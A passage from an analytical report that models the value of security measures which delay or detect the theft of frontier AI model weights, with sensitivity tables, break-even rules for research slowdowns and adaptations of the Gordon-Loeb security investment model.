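The baseline lag matters less with repeated theft than with a single theft. Raising it from 4 months to 14 made a three-month delay almost eight times as valuable for a single theft, but only doubles the value of delay here. A repeat thief with a long baseline lag nearly always has a stolen model worth using, so a two-month delay sets it back by almost two months, and an even longer lag does not make the delay more valuable. However, a longer lag makes theft far more rewarding. At 14 months, the thief gains 150 point-months a year, and the security measure removes only a fifth of that.

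The figure of 15.0 appears four times because, in each of those cases, the thief benefits only if it stole the latest generation it could be using by now. It has done so half the time, so two months of delay add one month to the average lag.

The table assumes the measure adds exactly two months. If it added only one, it would be worth 13.1 point-months a year, and if the thief's own preparations would have taken that long anyway, it would be worth nothing. This uncertainty matters about as much as the top two inputs. A developer can reduce it by paying a team of testers to attempt the theft with and without the measure.

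Step size needs a separate test, because it cannot change alone. A larger step means either faster progress or longer gaps between generations.

| Step size (points) | Value if spacing stays at 2 months | Value if pace stays at 1.25 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12.2 | 28.6 |
| 2.5 (base case) | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| 5 | 48.8 | 18.8 |

Doubling the step size doubles the measure's value in one column but cuts it by almost a quarter in the other. An analyst who reports that "larger steps make delay more valuable" is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that progress gets faster.

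### Changing several inputs together

None of the single changes made the measure worthless, but some pairs do. This table varies the absorption time and the baseline lag together.

| Absorption time | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 17.8 | 25.8 | 29.6 |
| 1 month | 15.0 | 24.4 | 29.5 |
| 4 months | 0 | 15.0 | 28.6 |

In the base case, raising the absorption time to four months lowers the measure's value by 9.4 point-months a year, and so does cutting the lag to four months. Making both changes leaves the measure worth nothing, rather than the 5.6 that would remain if the effects added up, because the delay and the absorption time together already exceed the lag (1 + 4 > 4). The thief's own models overtake every stolen one before it is ready, so there is no gain for extra delay to reduce. At a lag of 14 months, the same four-month absorption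 time hardly matters.

The baseline lag, absorption time and existing delay each have a low, base and high value, which gives 27 combinations. The security measure is worthless in six of them. A test that changes one input at a time finds such cases only if a single change is large enough to cross the limit.

Some combinations of values are more plausible than others. A developer with strong security probably has a longer delay and a lower chance of theft, and a state without its own AI industry probably has few chips. Testing a few plausible combinations is therefore more informative than setting every input to its lowest value or every input to its highest.

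| Situation | Changes from the test case | Gain removed (point-months a year) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared thief with lasting access to a fast-moving developer | Pace 2.4, theft chance 1, existing delay 0, absorption one week | 57.6 | 30% |
| Test case | None | 24.4 | 48% |
| State with few chips that relies on open-weight models | Lag 6, absorption 4 | 7.5 | 100% |
| Developer with strong existing security | Existing delay 2, theft chance 0.05 | 2.9 | 66% |

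The measure is worth most in the situation where it removes the smallest share of the gain. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its product eliminates all the benefit of theft to some states, but the product would be worth only an eighth as much against those states as against the most dangerous thief.

Some analysts instead sample thousands of combinations of input values and count how often each option comes out best. Commey did this for four ways of releasing a model, using 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, and repeated it with narrower and wider ranges. Controlled access, which means keeping the weights private and selling access, was best in 7.7% of combinations with the narrow ranges, 18.3% with the middle ranges and 32.3% with the wide ranges. Releasing the weights with safeguards was most often the best option with all three sets of ranges, but with the wide ranges it led controlled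 access by only about one percentage point. Commey warns against reading these shares as probabilities, since they reflect the ranges the analyst chose.

The ranking of inputs above has the same weakness. If the high figure for pace were 1.6 points a month instead of 2.4, pace would drop from first place to fourth. An analyst should therefore publish the ranges with the ranking and check that the preferred measure is still the best choice when the ranges are wider.

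### When slower research cancels the benefit

Security can slow a developer down. In Dean's forecast, the leading American company cuts access to its newest research methods from about 2,000 employees to 200, and later to 100. Dean assumes that AI does much of the research by then. A company that still depended on its human researchers could lose a lot of progress by keeping them from seeing one another's work.

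Added delay puts the thief further behind once, and the gap then stays the same. A slowdown costs the developer a little more of its lead every month. If a measure adds ΔD months to the thief's lag and slows the developer's progress by a fraction x, the developer has lost xT months of progress after T months. The two effects are equal when

T = ΔD / x

If a security measure adds two months of lag and slows research by 2%, the slowdown cancels out the added lag after 100 months. If it slows research by 20%, this happens after 10 months, and from then on the developer's lead is smaller than it would have been without the measure.

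ΔD in this rule is the increase in the thief's *lag*, which is often smaller than the increase in delay. In the test case, two months of delay add 1.6 months of lag, so the break-even points are about 81 months and 8 months.

The rule compares leads on a particular date. If the total lead over the whole period matters instead, the break-even time doubles, because the early months when the measure is ahead offset an equal number of later months when it is behind. A temporary slowdown does much less harm. If the 20% loss lasted only six months while staff adjusted, it would set progress back by 1.2 months, and the measure in the test case would stay ahead by 0.4 months permanently.

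All of this assumes that the rival keeps up its old pace. A rival that relied mainly on stolen models would slow down with the developer, which would make the break-even date later. The rule also counts slower research only as a drawback. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might count some of the slowdown as a benefit.

### Delay, prevention and early detection

The break-even rule can be used to compare measures that work in different ways. Suppose a thief gets into a developer's network and steals six generations of models over a year before the developer finds the thief. The thief then takes another year to get back in. With a one-month delay, the thief's average lag is 4.2 months. The table compares four improvements.

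| Improvement | Lag added (months) | Gain removed (point-months a year) | Slowdown that cancels it after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay each theft by two more months | 1.25 | 18.8 | 5.2% |
| Keep the thief out for two years instead of one | 0.94 | 14.2 | 3.9% |
| Find the thief after six months, or three thefts | 0.72 | 10.8 | 3.0% |
| Find the thief after the first theft | 1.55 | 23.2 | 6.4% |

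Detection is the most valuable of the four if it is very early and the least valuable if it takes six months. Dean expects that the US government would learn of a Chinese theft of the most advanced American model within a month. The older estimate for cyberattacks in general is an average of more than 200 days, which is closer to the third row. Detection also has to lead to eviction, so a developer that notices a theft but can't find how the intruder got in gains nothing by this measure.

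Monitoring may slow researchers less than restricting their access does, so detection could be the better choice even where it removes less of the thief's gain. If a monitoring system finds the thief after six months and slows research by 0.5%, the slowdown would take 12 years to cancel out the benefit. If access restrictions delay the theft for longer but slow research by 5%, it would take 25 months.

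The measures overlap, so together they are worth less than the sum of their separate values. Once the developer can find the thief after the first theft, two more months of delay add 0.71 months of lag instead of 1.25. Suppose the delay costs $10 million a year and detection costs $15 million. On its own, the delay costs $0.53 million per point-month removed, and detection costs $0.65 million. Adding detection to the delay removes another 15.2 point-months, at $0.99 million each. A government willing to pay up to $0.8 million per point-month would want either measure alone, but not both.

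The overlap may disappear if monitoring can catch thieves while they are still copying, because slower copying then makes detection more likely.

### How much to spend

Economists have a standard model for deciding how much to spend on security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm that could lose valuable information. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds with the firm's present defences, and S(z) the lower chance after it spends a further z dollars. H is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The firm should choose z to maximise

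[v − S(z)] × H − z

A security measure's net benefit is the expected loss it avoids, minus its cost. A firm should stop spending when the last dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before. For two broad families of functions with this property, they prove that the best level of spending is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vH.

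The 37% figure follows if each dollar removes the same small fraction c of the remaining risk, so that S(z) = v × e^(−cz). The net benefit is then greatest when the firm spends z = ln(y)/c, where y = cvH. As a fraction of the expected loss, this is ln(y)/y, which peaks at 1/e when y = e. At that point, the firm spends 37% of its expected loss and reduces the chance of a breach by 63%. If security is more or less effective than this, the firm should spend a smaller fraction.

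The model also implies that a firm should sometimes leave its most vulnerable information unprotected. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with $400,000 at stake, extra security pays only if the chance of a successful attack is between about 10% and 70%. Above 70%, each dollar spent reduces the risk too little to justify the cost. A developer facing a top-tier intelligence service may well be in this position. Delaying the theft is attractive in that case because it doesn't require keeping the thief out.

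But the model assigns no value to delay. It covers a single period in which every decision and outcome happens at once, so a loss either occurs or doesn't. If a measure delays a theft that is sure to happen by three months, the chance of a breach is still 100% and the calculated benefit is zero. Yet in the base case for a single theft of a fixed AI model, that delay removes 75% of the thief's gain.

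To use the model for delay, a developer can replace the chance of a breach with the share of the gain left to the thief. For a fixed target, that share is (1 − D/(L − a))². If every month of delay costs the same, the share left after spending z dollars is

(1 − z/b)²

where b is the price of enough delay to remove the whole gain. This function has already appeared in the debate about the 37% limit. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, disproved the conjecture that the limit was universal by using functions of the form v(1 − z/b)^n, which fall to zero at a finite cost. With n just above 2, the best level of spending can come arbitrarily close to 50% of the expected loss.

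The ceiling on spending for delay bought at a constant price is therefore 50% of the loss, not 37%. Suppose a theft is certain without the spending, each point-month is worth $1 million, and each month of delay costs $3.75 million. An immediate theft would do $22.5 million of harm. The first three months of delay remove 6.9, 5.6 and 4.4 point-months, so each is worth more than it costs. The fourth removes 3.1, which is worth less than its cost. The developer should therefore buy three months for $11.25 million, half of the loss.

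The ceiling on spending is higher still against a thief who steals every generation. Each month of delay removes the same 15 point-months a year until the thief gains nothing, so returns don't diminish. If a month of delay costs less than $15 million a year, the developer should buy all six months, and otherwise none. Its spending could approach 100% of the loss, which is also Willemson's result as n falls to 1. In practice, the price of delay probably rises as the cheap options run out, which would lower the ceiling.

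*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion. Gordon and Loeb hold the chance of an attack fixed, but this model includes an attacker who weighs the costs and benefits of attacking. The defender's best choice can then jump between spending nothing and spending as much as the full potential loss. For a wide range of vulnerabilities, Gordon and Loeb's model recommends too little spending.

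Three other changes are necessary for model weights:

- **Harm to outsiders.** The 37% applies to the firm's own loss. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, review work showing that the socially best level of spending can exceed 100% of the firm's own expected loss once the harm to others is about 1.7 times as large. If outsiders bore 99% of the harm from a stolen model, the ceiling would be 37 times the developer's own loss.
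- **Wear.** A thief eventually finds ways around a defence. In the model that Krutilla and colleagues develop, the yearly cost of security equipment is the return the money could have earned elsewhere plus the value the equipment loses. A $10 million system that loses 20% of its value a year, at a 10% rate of return, costs $3 million a year. That is the figure to compare with point-months per year.
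- **Slower research.** The cost z has to include lost progress as well as money. For a company whose lead is worth billions of dollars, a 1% slowdown could easily cost more than the equipment.

Gordon and Loeb also exclude national assets and catastrophic losses, because people facing a possible catastrophe will pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. That exclusion applies to frontier models, so the 37% limit is a poor guide to what a government should spend on protecting them.

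### Common errors and their direction

Most mistakes in valuing a delay push the answer in a predictable direction. The table applies four of them to the test case and gives the results in point-months a year.

| Error | Correct value | Value with the error | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a baseline lag of 7 months when the true lag is 4 | 15.0 | 24.4 | 63% too high |
| Using release dates when only the developer holds models back, for three months | 28.1 | 24.4 | 13% too low |
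| Counting the added delay a second time, as a halved theft chance | 24.4 | 36.6 | 50% too high |
| Treating runs of six thefts as independent | 18.8 | 24.4 | 30% too high |

**The wrong baseline.** Overestimating the thief's lag behind the frontier makes the delay look too valuable. An analyst can overestimate it by comparing the frontier with the thief's own models and forgetting better ones the thief could download. The estimate also depends on how the lag is measured. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that a follower's model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier frontier model, so the analyst has to choose between the nearest one above and the nearest one below. In Epoch AI's September table, DeepSeek V4 Pro falls between o3-pro, released 10.4 months before it, and GPT-5, released 8.5 months before it. Instead of choosing, scaling01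 prefers to fit smooth lines to both sides' progress. A simpler version of this method, drawing a straight line between the two American models, gives a lag of 9.1 months.

Public release dates can understate the rival's lag. If the developer keeps each model private for three months and the rival releases its models immediately, the true lag is ten months when the public lag is seven. Using the public lag makes the estimated value of the delay slightly too low, but it makes the thief's estimated total gain much too low, at 51 point-months a year instead of 92. The error therefore matters more for decisions about preventing theft than for decisions about delaying it. The public lag is correct if both sides wait equally long before release.

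**Delay can be double-counted.** A measure that slows copying also reduces the number of thefts completed in the first year. Because the delay causes that reduction, counting both would count the same benefit twice. A lower chance of theft deserves separate credit only if some thefts fail permanently, for example because the developer catches the thief. Adding up the delays from several measures also double-counts if thieves can work on them at the same time. If one thief can spend three months getting past one barrier while a colleague spends the same three months on another, the two barriers delay the theft by three months, not six.

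**Assumed independence.** Extra delay is worth less against intruders who stay inside a network and steal several generations in a row. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models a related pattern in which each attack temporarily makes further attacks more likely. With the settings of one simulation, each attack directly triggers an average of 0.6 more, and those trigger others in turn, so the long-run rate of attacks is two and a half times the background rate. In the model, a defender who raises spending after an attack does considerably better than one with a fixed budget. However, the success of one attack does not affect the next, so the model leaves out the hidden intruder who matters most here.

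Assuming independence can also make security look less valuable than it is, as in the earlier example of a chip shortage that slows all the thief's other routes at once.

A report that a measure is "worth $24 million a year" combines an estimate of 24 point-months with a judgement that each is worth $1 million. Readers who disagree with the judgement can substitute their own value only if the report gives both numbers. The assumption that harm is proportional to the thief's lead is easier to overlook, and it can change which measure appears more valuable. The last table compares adding two months of delay with halving the chance of theft, assuming independent thefts as in the test case.

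| What the harm depends on | Share removed by the delay | Share removed by halving the theft chance |
|---|---|---|
| Being ahead of its own models at all | 14% | 34% |
| The size of the lead | 48% | 42% |
| The size of the lead, squared | 68% | 46% |

The developer should make theft less likely if any lead at all is dangerous, and slower if the danger comes from large leads, since delay reduces the thief's largest leads. Under the usual assumption in the middle row, the two measures look nearly equal, and a single total would not show that the choice depends on the weight.
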